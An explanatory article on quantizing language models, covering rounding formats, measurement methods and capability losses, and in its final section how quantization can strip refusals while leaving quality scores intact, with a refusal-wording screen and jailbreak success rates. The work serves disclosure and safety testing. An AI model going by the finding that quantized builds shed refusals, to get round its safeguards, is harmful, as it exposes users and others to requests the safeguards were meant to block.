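# Disclosing how AI models perform after quantization

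## What quantization does to a model, and who does it

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, which are set during training. A mid-sized model has tens of billions of them. Developers usually release models with 16 bits per weight. Quantization means storing the weights, or computing with them, in fewer bits, such as 8, 4 or sometimes 2. A quantized model needs less memory, runs on cheaper hardware and often generates text faster, because much of the generation time is spent reading weights from memory.

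Quantization introduces rounding errors that change nearly every weight a little, so a quantized model is not exactly the model its developer trained and tested. The reference build is the version the developer treats as authoritative, and a quantized build is a lower-precision version that someone makes from it. Many people use only quantized builds. According to *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026), people who run a language model on their own machine now usually download a quantized file from a public site.

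### Rounding, scales and outliers

Take four weights: 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04. A signed 4-bit integer has sixteen possible values, from −8 to 7, so the weights first have to fit that range. The quantizing program picks one number for the whole group, the scale, divides each weight by it, rounds to the nearest integer, and stores the integers together with the scale. When the model runs, software multiplies the integers by the scale to recover approximate weights. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives the general formula, which for this simple case is:

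q = clip(round(w / s), −8, 7)  and  ŵ = s × q

Here w is the original weight, s the scale, q the stored integer and ŵ the recovered weight. "Clip" moves any value outside the range to the nearest end of the range. With a scale of 0.1, the four recovered weights are 0.1, −0.7, 0.3 and 0. No weight changes by more than 0.04, but the one closest to zero becomes exactly 0.

If the −0.70 weight were −7.0 instead, it would need the integer −70 at the old scale, and clipping would return it as −0.8. To preserve the −7.0, the program has to raise the scale to about 1.0, and then all the other weights round to zero.

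| Original weight | Integer at scale 0.1 | Recovered | With −7.0 in the group: integer at scale 1.0 | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.70, then −7.0 | −7 | −0.7 | −7 | −7.0 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each extra bit roughly halves the gap between neighbouring values, which by Kurt's approximation cuts the variance of the rounding error to a quarter. But the gap also grows in proportion to the largest weight in the group. If that weight is ten times larger, the other weights lose more than three bits of precision. Real models do contain such large weights. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) reports far more extreme values in the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than a bell curve would produce.

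Most formats therefore give each small block of weights its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its block. llama.cpp, the open-source program behind much local use of language models, stores models in a file format called GGUF. The older 4-bit types in GGUF use blocks of 32 weights, while the newer "K-quants" use super-blocks of 256, split into smaller groups whose scales are often quantized too.

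Recent chips also support 4-bit floating-point formats, whose possible values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives) lie closer together near zero. MXFP4 groups weights into blocks of 32 and NVFP4 into blocks of 16, and each block has its own 8-bit scale. *Four Over Six* (2025) reports that these small blocks preserve the outliers almost exactly, and that most of the remaining error falls on values just below a block's maximum. Counting the scale, an MXFP4 block needs 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 per weight, and an NVFP4 block needs 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 per weight.

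Some parts of a model also tolerate rounding worse than others, and converters, the people or companies who make quantized builds, often leave those parts at higher precision. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used two builds that were both labeled "4-bit" but kept different parts at 16 bits. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many parallel sub-networks called experts. The converter of the DeepSeek-V3 build kept one component of the attention mechanism at 16 bits, while the converter of the Kimi K2 build rounded only the experts and kept all the attention projections, among other parts, at 16 bits. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide recommends mixing precisions in general, because a good mixture gives much lower error for slightly more bits.

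A converter can do better than rounding every weight to the nearest available value, because some weights affect the model's output far more than others. To find out which, converters run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and record its internal signals. GPTQ, a widely used method, chooses rounded weights Ŵ that minimise ‖XŴ − XW‖², the squared change in a layer's output on the calibration inputs X. AWQ enlarges the important groups of weights before rounding, as *MX+* (2025) describes, so that the rounding error is smaller relative to them. For GGUF files, the usual tool is the importance matrix, or imatrix, which holds statistics on the model's internal signals. llama.cpp uses these to decide which rounding errors matter most when it sets each block's scale. The maintainers call using an imatrix "highly recommended" in the documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool.

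The choice of sample text can affect the result. *GSQ* (2026) reduced Kimi K2.5 from 4 bits to 2 using sample text that was mostly mathematics and code. The model still did well on mathematics and programming tests but did worse on science questions. The loss was much smaller for the next version, Kimi K2.6, which was quantized with more varied text, though the change of model may also explain part of the difference. Patodiya compared sample texts on a single 3-billion-weight coding model. At four low-precision settings, the model solved 6 to 13 more tasks out of 164 with an importance matrix from Python code than with one from Wikipedia text. Two files with the same name and size can therefore differ in quality because their makers chose different sample text.

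### Weights, activations and the KV cache

Besides its weights, which stay fixed once training ends, a running model has activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer. Converters can quantize these too, which speeds up the arithmetic and saves memory, but this is harder than quantizing weights. Activations change with every input, as *PhaseQuant* (2026) explains, so nobody can inspect them all in advance. Egiazarian and colleagues also cite outliers up to 100 times the average.

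Engineers write the bit widths of a model's weights and activations as a short code. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. In October 2024, Red Hat, a software company that publishes quantized models, said its W4A16 builds of Llama 3.1 were about 3.5 times smaller than the originals and suited a single user waiting for a reply. Its W8A8 builds were about half the original size and suited servers with many simultaneous requests. The W8A8 builds came in an integer version for older chips and a floating-point version, FP8, which is simpler to produce but needs newer chips.

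Finally, developers can quantize the KV cache, a record of the text so far (the "keys" and "values" of the attention mechanism) that saves the model from processing the whole text again for each new word. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and, according to *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026), can dominate memory use in long ones. Storing it at 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes Alibaba's serving software, which does this as a separate step from quantizing the weights.

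The separation matters a good deal for disclosure. The file fixes the precision of the weights, but whoever runs the model can choose the precision of the KV cache afterwards, and the file's name doesn't show that choice. The file doesn't fully determine the precision of the activations either. Kurt notes that llama.cpp, whose formats quantize only weights, sometimes rounds activations to 8 bits during a single operation.

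### Rounding after training, or training for the rounding

GPTQ, AWQ and the GGUF formats are all methods of post-training quantization, which means rounding a finished model's weights without retraining it. This needs no training data and comparatively little computing power, so volunteers can do it.

The alternative is quantization-aware training, in which the developer trains or fine-tunes the model to work at low precision. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The training program keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights. At each step it rounds them, computes the model's output from the rounded values, measures the error, and applies the correction to the master copy. Without that copy, training would stall, because a correction of 0.001 to a weight of 0.33 disappears if the program stores only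 the integer 3. Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the program would have no direction in which to adjust the weights. The standard fix is to ignore the rounding when computing corrections. Over many steps, training produces weights that work well after rounding.

An example is *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a model with a trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot used quantization-aware training in the last phase of development, with 4-bit integers (INT4) for the expert sub-networks, and reports all of the model's benchmark scores at that precision. The company went further with *Kimi K3* (2026), which has MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. On Kimi K3's Hugging Face page, a user asked whether the company would release the "full fp16 precision model" instead of keeping it locked away, and other users replied that the 4-bit version is the model.

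They were right in the sense that matters here. Moonshot's training run probably did have master weights at higher precision, and the company may still hold them. But the training optimised the output of the rounded weights, and Moonshot's published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking belong to the rounded weights. The master weights, run without rounding, would be a model that nobody had trained for use or published results on. Moonshot does tell users how to get a 16-bit copy of Kimi K2 Thinking, which is to unpack the INT4 file. That puts the same rounded values into larger containers, much as writing 0.3 as 0.3000 adds no information. (Moonshot also describes the INT4 speed-up as "lossless", but its model card has no higher-precision scores against which to check the word.)

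So the reference build is not always 16-bit, and "unquantized" is a poor name for it. A natively 4-bit model can still have quantized builds, such as the 2-bit build of Kimi K2.5 and the NVFP4 conversion described in NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for Kimi K3.

### Effective bits per weight

Scales take up space and converters mix precisions, so the "4" in a precision label such as INT4 or Q4_K_M is only a rough guide to size. A better measure is the effective bits per weight:

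effective bits per weight = 8 × (bytes that the weights occupy) ÷ (number of weights)

A model with 27 billion weights takes 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, because 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 is 54 billion bytes. It takes 17.7 GB at 5.24 bits and 13.5 GB at exactly 4 bits. Anyone who knows a file's size and the model's number of weights can calculate the average bits per weight, which is often higher than the number in the format's name. For example, the llama.cpp maintainers measured 4.89 bits per weight for Q4_K_M on an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

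People mix up gigabytes (GB) and gibibytes (GiB). A gigabyte is a billion bytes, and a gibibyte is about 7% more. On the page for *Qwen3.6 27B Calibrated*, a converter lists a file of "13.26 GB" at 4.23 bits per weight. That size works out to 3.93 bits per weight if it is in GB and 4.22 if it is in GiB, so the converter almost certainly meant GiB.

### From developer to user

That file is one of many versions of Qwen3.6-27B, a model with about 27 billion weights that Alibaba released in April 2026. Tracing how the model reaches its users shows what each party knows about it.

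Alibaba, the developer, knows the precision of its own build and has tested that build. Other companies then republish its benchmark results alongside their quantized versions. On its *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF* page, for instance, BatiAI repeats Alibaba's comparison of the model with a much larger one, above commands for downloading BatiAI's own 3-bit and 4-bit versions. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF* page also reproduces Alibaba's description, including a sentence about the file format that applies to the original files but not the GGUF ones.

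The converter comes next and knows the most about the quantized build: the source files, the format, the mix of precisions and the calibration text. Converters vary a lot in how much of this they disclose. On the page *Qwen3.6 27B i1 GGUF*, the volunteer mradermacher supplies the importance matrix for others to reuse, and offers builds down to 7.2 GB, or about 2.1 bits per weight, with the note "for the desperate". On *qwen36 27b GGUF*, Atomic Chat assures readers that it worked from the original weights with an importance matrix. *Quantization Details*, which covers a 4.00-bit version, lists the method, the software version, the converter's motherboard and the amount of calibration text.

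These facts describe how the converter made the file, and a user cannot infer from them how well the model works. Some converters do test their models. Mirai compared its 4-bit version with the 16-bit original on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and found that the difference was within random noise. That is useful evidence, but one benchmark doesn't show whether quantization affected the model's coding, handling of long documents or refusals of harmful requests.

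Most quantized files reach users through a registry, a public site such as Hugging Face or the Ollama library where people download models. A registry displays the precision label. It may also convert the models itself, as Patodiya notes, or it may only store what volunteers upload. Patodiya examined the Ollama library and a sample of popular Hugging Face files and found no record of a functional test on the registry pages or in the files' metadata. A few of the files did not work at all.

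Other users reach a model through a host, a company that runs it on its own machines and sells access. The host sets the precision of the weights and the KV cache, but its customers see only what it chooses to publish. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) page reproduces Moonshot's scores and the note that they are for INT4, but gives no separate results for NVIDIA's own service. Featherless' *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) page labels the same model "FP8", although it is natively INT4. Featherless may simply have unpacked the 4-bit weights into a wider format, but readers cannot tell from the label alone.

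The end user has a model's name, perhaps a precision label, and scores that usually come from a different build. The developer has test results but cannot know which build a given person is running. The converter or host knows the precision but may never have measured its effect. The user can end up uninformed even if no one is hiding anything, because each party has only part of the information and no common practice requires them to pass it on.

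## How much capability quantized models lose

The loss depends heavily on the number of bits. In most published tests, 8-bit builds score about as well as the reference build. Good 4-bit builds typically lose zero to three percentage points on average, though a few fail badly on particular tasks. At 3 bits, small models can lose much of their ability to reason. People also disagree about the size of the loss because they measure it differently.

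### Perplexity and divergence

The cheapest measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The formula uses the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Measuring perplexity requires no questions or marked answers, but because it is an average, it may barely change when rounding makes some of the right tokens less likely and others more likely. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) saw roughly this pattern in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. When they compared models token by token, the quantized model's log-probabilities looked like the original model's with symmetric noise added.

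KL divergence avoids the cancellation by comparing the two builds directly:

KL = average over positions of Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities from the reference build and the quantized build, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The sum is zero when the two builds agree exactly and positive otherwise, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel out.

A large change is not always harmful, though. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 quantized builds of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model. Across all the builds, higher KL divergence went with lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the builds closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from chance. With only 16 or 17 builds in each of these groups, a weak relationship may still exist.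 But KL divergence seems much better at identifying damaged builds than at choosing between two good ones.

Divergence figures from different test texts are also hard to compare. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 altered copies of 19 models and counted how often the most likely next token changed. The same KL divergence could correspond to four times as many changes for one model and text as for another. Felicio recommends using total variation, half the sum of |p − q|, because it roughly equals the share of top choices that changed. A total variation of 0.05 means that about 5% changed.

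### Answer flips and McNemar's test

A benchmark score is closer to what users care about, but it can also hide changes. Suppose a reference build and a quantized build each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The quantized build may still have missed 40 questions that the reference build got right, and correctly answered 40 that the reference build got wrong. Those 80 changes are called answer flips, and the flip rate is 8%.

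Dutta and colleagues introduced the flip rate as a measure for quantized language models. They compared six quantization schemes on seven tasks and found that accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, while flip rates reached 13.6%. They did not count a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip.

Gains nearly match losses even though a random change on a four-option question is more likely to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one. This is because models usually have lower confidence in their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more often. When Dutta and colleagues quantized Llama 2 70B to 4 bits, 13.2% of its wrong answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones.

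Now suppose the quantized build loses 50 answers and gains 30. Its score falls to 68%. To judge whether this could be chance, a tester can use McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 920 questions on which the builds agree. If quantization did no harm on average, each of the 80 flips would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is:

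(b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 30)² / 80 = 5.0

| | Lost | Gained | New score | Flip rate | Statistic | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First case | 40 | 40 | 70% | 8% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Second case | 50 | 30 | 68% | 8% | 5.0 | 0.025 |

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The exact coin-toss probabilities give a p-value of 0.033, or about 0.016 if the tester looks only for losses. The second build has probably got worse. The first changed just as many answers but shows no sign of a loss, although a test of 1,000 questions cannot rule out a true loss of nearly two points.

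A tester who treated 70% and 68% as scores from two unrelated samples would calculate a standard error of about 2.1 points and dismiss the drop as noise. Pairing the answers reduces the standard error to about 0.9 points. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends the exact, losses-only version of the test for quantized models, and uses it to detect a drop of 0.3 points across about 20,000 questions. The test requires the result for every question, so nobody can run it from two published averages.

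### Two verdicts from late 2024

In October 2024, Red Hat published results from over half a million evaluations of Llama 3.1 in three sizes. On an older set of benchmarks, every quantized build kept more than 99% of the original model's average score. On a harder set, the builds kept close to 99% on average and never less than 96%. On coding tests, the 4-bit builds kept 98.9%. Red Hat blamed the bad reputation of quantized models on oversensitive tests, on models that react to small changes in how a conversation is formatted, and on poor tuning of popular quantization methods. Red Hat was testing its own builds and had tuned them on the older benchmarks, so the harder set is better evidence.

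A month later, Paul Gauthier tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B coding model on the code-editing benchmark for Aider, his coding assistant. *Quantization matters* (Willison, 2024) reports that the original 16-bit weights scored 71.4%, as did a 16-bit file from the Ollama library. Ollama's 4-bit Q4_K_M file scored 53.4%.

Quantizing to 4 bits lowered the score by about one percent in one case and by 18 points in the other, and the format alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Kurt compared 13 llama.cpp formats on Llama 3.1 8B, and Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format, did well. Some of the results are below. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the average covers five benchmarks.

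| Format | Reduction in file size | GSM8K | MMLU | Average | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | none | 77.6 | 63.5 | 69.5 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 47% | 77.5 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 7.33 |
| Q5_0 | 65% | 79.1 | 63.2 | 69.9 | 7.43 |
| Q5_K_S | 65% | 75.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 7.43 |
| Q4_K_M | 69% | 77.4 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 7.56 |
| Q3_K_M | 75% | 73.2 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 77% | 68.3 | 59.3 | 65.5 | 8.96 |

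The two 5-bit formats have the same perplexity but differ by more than three points on mathematics. Some of that difference may be chance, and Kurt warns against reading much into small gains over the 16-bit model. The 9-point drop for Q3_K_S is much harder to attribute to chance, and it is more than twice the drop in the average.

These results are for a different model on different tasks, so they don't prove that Gauthier's file was faulty. Small errors are also more likely to cause failure when a model edits code in a required format than when it answers multiple-choice questions. The software may also have affected Gauthier's result. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit build of Llama 3.3 70B in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, its score fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. They spot-checked the same build in other software, found a much smaller drop, and concluded that vLLM probably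 had a bug. Willison's post gives no runtime settings for the Aider test. The post is good evidence that one downloaded file worked badly in one person's set-up, but weak evidence that 4-bit quantization lowered the tested model's score by 18 points.

The loss also depends on the quantization method. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) quantized Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, to 4 bits in five ways. Simple rounding to the nearest value lowered the average score across six reasoning benchmarks by 11.3 points. GPTQ lowered it by 0.9 points, and AWQ caused no measurable loss. At 3 bits, the choice of calibration text had an even larger effect. A GPTQ build calibrated on Wikipedia text averaged 28%, while one calibrated on worked mathematics averaged 65%.

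The wording of a prompt can affect scores more than quantization does. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, tried three prompt templates on MMLU, and scores varied by 2 to 10 points between them. The largest change from quantization in their tests was 3.2 points. The range across templates is rough because they used only 50 questions for each, but two testers who word their prompts differently could easily disagree about a one-point loss.

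### Long documents and other languages

Most of the tests so far use short questions. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) used longer tasks in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, with about 9,700 test examples. They ran five models (two sizes of Llama 3.1 and three of Qwen 2.5) at 16 bits and with five quantization methods. Three of the tasks had long inputs, up to 128,000 tokens: finding facts hidden in English text, finding them in text in 26 languages, and judging claims about whole books. In the other two, the models wrote biographies and short stories.

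At 8 bits, the two methods lost an average of 0.2 and 0.8 points, but the paper is inconsistent about which method lost which amount. At 4 bits, the average loss was 1.8 points for AWQ, 2.7 for GPTQ and 6.9 for NF4, a format whose 16 possible values suit weights that follow a bell curve.

Losses varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With NF4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on the multilingual retrieval task, while Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of nearly the same size, gained 0.6. If every pair of model and task counts equally, Llama's loss on that task accounts for about 2.4 points of NF4's 6.9-point average loss. Losses also tended to grow with the length of the input and were usually worse outside English. On the same retrieval task, NF4 lowered scores by 14 points in widely used languages other than English and by 8.4 in languages with little online text, while no 4-bit method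 lowered English scores by more than 4.6 points.

NF4 shows how much a short test can miss. Zhuang and colleagues tested it on four older models with four multiple-choice benchmarks in English, and no score moved by more than 3.2 points. With 500 questions per benchmark, they could reliably detect only losses of about 4 points anyway, by their own estimate. Someone who had seen only those results might reasonably call NF4 safe, and Mekala and colleagues note that it is the default 4-bit method in Hugging Face's software and in vLLM. (NF4 uses different values and scales from MXFP4 and NVFP4, so its results do not carry over to them.)

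### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which gives small errors more chances to build up. At 4 bits, a good method usually preserves their accuracy. Lian and colleagues found that 4-bit builds of the larger Qwen3-30B scored, on average, within a point of the original or above it, but the study used only 100 questions per benchmark, and 30 for a mathematics competition.

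Models lose much more capability at 3 bits, especially small models. Qwen3-4B with 3-bit AWQ lost 26.8 points on reasoning benchmarks but only 3.3 on general ones, so a test of general knowledge would not have shown most of the loss. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-weight model fell from 85.6% to 47.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the same method. A 14-billion-weight model from the same family lost only 4 points on average.

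The quantized model also wrote 4.5 times as much before answering. It could often still do the mathematics but had become worse at stopping. In about half of its wrong answers (139 of 265), it had found the right solution and then abandoned it, compared with 19 of the original model's 72 wrong answers.

Longer reasoning takes more time and money even when the answer is right, and accuracy scores do not reflect this. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B with 4-bit GPTQ wrote 12% more reasoning on average. In one test of the same model, a 4-bit build produced each token faster but took 292 seconds to finish a benchmark, compared with 285 for the original.

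Rounding values other than the weights can matter just as much. Some newer models summarise the earlier text in a compact "recurrent state", which partly replaces the KV cache. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that rounding this state to 4 bits with a simple method left a Kimi model with almost no correct answers on two mathematics competitions, and its outputs ran nearly to the length limit. A more careful rounding method preserved the model's accuracy.

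### Agents and tool use

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a database or a program runner. It can often recover from its own mistakes, so quantization may make its behaviour worse without changing its final score.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests for a shop and a telecoms company. It tested ten combinations of model and setting at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and found no significant change in any final score. But in the telecoms setting, 38.3% of tool calls by the 4-bit build of Google's Gemma 4 31B were to tools it did not have, against 19.5% for the original. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, which was usually enough for the agent to recover. When the researchers recounted the results with only two failures allowed, the gap between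 the builds grew from 1.3 points to 16.7.

In a live system, each failed call might cost money or alter a customer's record, so the stricter count may be closer to what a business would experience. But only two of the ten combinations showed a significant rise in errors at 4 bits, and 8-bit weights caused no significant harm in any of them. Quantization mostly made the agents repeat mistakes they already made at full precision, so a model's full-precision error log gives some warning of the risk.

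Quantization can also change how coding agents behave while barely changing their scores. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four models 115 competition problems three times each and found no significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits. With AWQ, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 25 problems across all the runs, down from 27. But the original had solved 17 of its 27 without running any code, while the 4-bit version solved none that way and so depended on having a tool to test its answers. The problems were also so hard that no model solved more than 14%, which makes the lack of a significant loss less reassuring. The 32-billion-weight model fell from 13.9% to 10.7% with AWQ, a drop just short of statistical significance.

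The evidence on how quantization affects an agent's recovery from tool failures it didn't cause is too inconsistent to give a figure. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit builds under five prompts. For a Qwen model, the results ranged across the prompts from a 35-point advantage for 8 bits to a 50-point advantage for 4 bits.

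### Is any quantized build "lossless"?

In computing, "lossless" normally means that the original can be recovered exactly, as with a zip file. Rounding a model's weights discards information, so it is not lossless in this sense. People who call a quantized model lossless usually mean that it scores no lower than the original.

Even an unchanged model does not give exactly the same answers twice. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total slightly, and that order can vary from run to run. Kübler and colleagues ran the same 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 questions, and 1.3% of the results flipped. With different hardware or software, 2.4% to 2.8% flipped. They then tested quantized builds, several of them from Red Hat:

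| Build | Change in score (points) | Flip rate | Significant loss? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same model run again | +0.02 | 1.3% | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FP8 | +0.04 | 8.7% | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit weights with FP8 KV cache and attention | −0.79 | 9.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, W4A16 | −1.73 | 12.6% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B, FP8 | −0.20 | 3.2% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B, W8A8 | −0.61 | 4.2% | Yes |

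The W4A16 build of the 8B model kept about 96% of the original's score, which fits Red Hat's own figures. Red Hat had reported "no discernible differences" on average across its builds, but the difference in this one was easy to detect with a paired test. The FP8 cache result matters because the weights were the original ones, so a user who checked the file would have found nothing wrong.

Kübler and colleagues use these results to argue against judging builds by their flip rate. The first FP8 build and the FP8 cache have nearly the same flip rate, but only one shows a loss, so no fixed flip rate can separate good builds from bad ones. Still, a flip rate of 8.7% is several times what a change of hardware or software produces, so FP8 did change many individual answers. That matters to anyone who has checked a system's answers one by one and expects them to stay the same. If testers publish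 the numbers of lost and gained answers, readers can calculate the flip rate and run McNemar's test.

The FP8 build of Llama 3.1 8B has the best case here for being called "lossless". Its results make an average loss of more than about 0.3 points on these benchmarks unlikely, but this applies only to this model and these tasks. When Mekala and colleagues asked models to write stories that met a list of requirements, the share of requirements met was 1.8 percentage points lower for FP8 builds than for the originals, a statistically significant loss.

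## How quantization changes refusals and bias

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and to avoid repeating stereotypes, and many publish test results for both. They usually measure the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests a model declines, on the reference build. Anyone who runs a quantized build has to decide whether the result still applies.

Quantizing a model to 8 bits per weight usually leaves its refusals and bias unchanged. At 4 bits, results in published tests range from no measurable change to the loss of most refusals. Below 3 bits, large changes are common.

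Quantization may damage refusals more easily than knowledge. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier findings that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, and that a single direction in the model's activations largely controls it. A small error in those tokens or that direction could therefore turn a refusal into an answer while leaving the model's general ability intact.

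### Builds that kept their quality and lost refusals

To save time, a converter might test only a build's general quality and take a good score as a sign that its refusals have survived too. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) checked this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format. The six models had roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. Eleven of the combinations used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits, and the rest used GGUF types going down to 2 bits.

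Kadadekar looked for builds whose quality score stayed within 2 points of the original while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. The quality score is BERTScore, which measures how closely a model's text matches a reference answer. Nine builds met both criteria, and a tenth just missed because its quality score fell by 2.1 points.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate (points) |
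| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

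Seven of the nine are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The GGUF builds did much better at 4 bits and above. Kadadekar also had another language model, Gemma 3 12B, judge the answers. By Gemma's judgments, the refusal rate changed by no more than 2.7 points in any Q4_K_M or Q5_K_M build, while the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after the full set of safety checks.

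A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, but no person checked the labels. According to the paper, all ten builds in the table stayed in their categories. That seems to conflict with the first judge's figures for Q3_K_S, where the largest change was 8.2 points, below the paper's threshold.

The AWQ and GPTQ results also warrant some caution. Rounding a model's weights is unlikely to improve its writing by 8 points, so something else may have changed. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds through Ollama but used different software for AWQ and GPTQ, and the 16-bit baselines seem to belong to the GGUF series. If the programs formatted conversations differently, that could explain some of the lost refusals. The results still count against the shortcut, because the quality score didn't reflect the lost refusals, whatever caused them.

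The paper also compares every quality measure with every safety measure, model by model. In all 36 pairings, the two measures moved in the same direction in some models and in opposite directions in others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would show the same pattern only one time in 32 (2 × ½⁶), and nearly every pairing would be split by chance.

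### A screen based on refusal wording

Full safety tests take time, so Kadadekar devised a faster screen. A chat model usually opens its refusals with the same few phrases. In the damaged builds, these openings became more varied and the refusals grew longer. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines changes from the original model in four measures: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the proportion of openings that are unique, how evenly the refusals are spread across openings, and their average length.

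RTSI = Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is the size of each change, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the builds in the study. The weight wᵢ is larger for features that followed the loss of refusals more closely. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk and a score of 0.40 or more as high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.43. In that build, the share of refusals that began with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

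With a cutoff of 0.10, the screen flagged all ten builds in the table and cleared 23 of the other 35. The proportion of unique openings alone would have caught nine of the ten.

Kadadekar chose the screen's features, weights and cutoffs using the same 45 quantized builds used to test it. Recalculating the weights with each build left out in turn gave the same result, but this is only a partial check because the features and cutoffs did not change. Even without this problem, ten catches out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 72%. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the screen for larger models, other languages, longer conversations and different judges, and does not treat a low score as proof of safety. The screen also needs answers from both builds to the same harmful requests, so it mainly saves the work of judging them.

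### Quantization and sampling temperature

A study of more models was more reassuring about 4-bit builds. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They also tried six values of the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token. They collected about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations and had a panel of six AI models judge them.

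At 4 bits, the share of successful attacks stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest rise was in SmolLM3-3B, from 18.5% to 36.0%. This model was already the weakest of the nine at 16 bits.

Temperature had a larger effect on individual answers. At a temperature of 1, the decision flip rate reached 53.0% among vulnerable models, although average attack success changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature generally did not worsen each other's effects. The paper's compounding index, which is negative when the combined harm is less than the sum of the two separate effects, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045.

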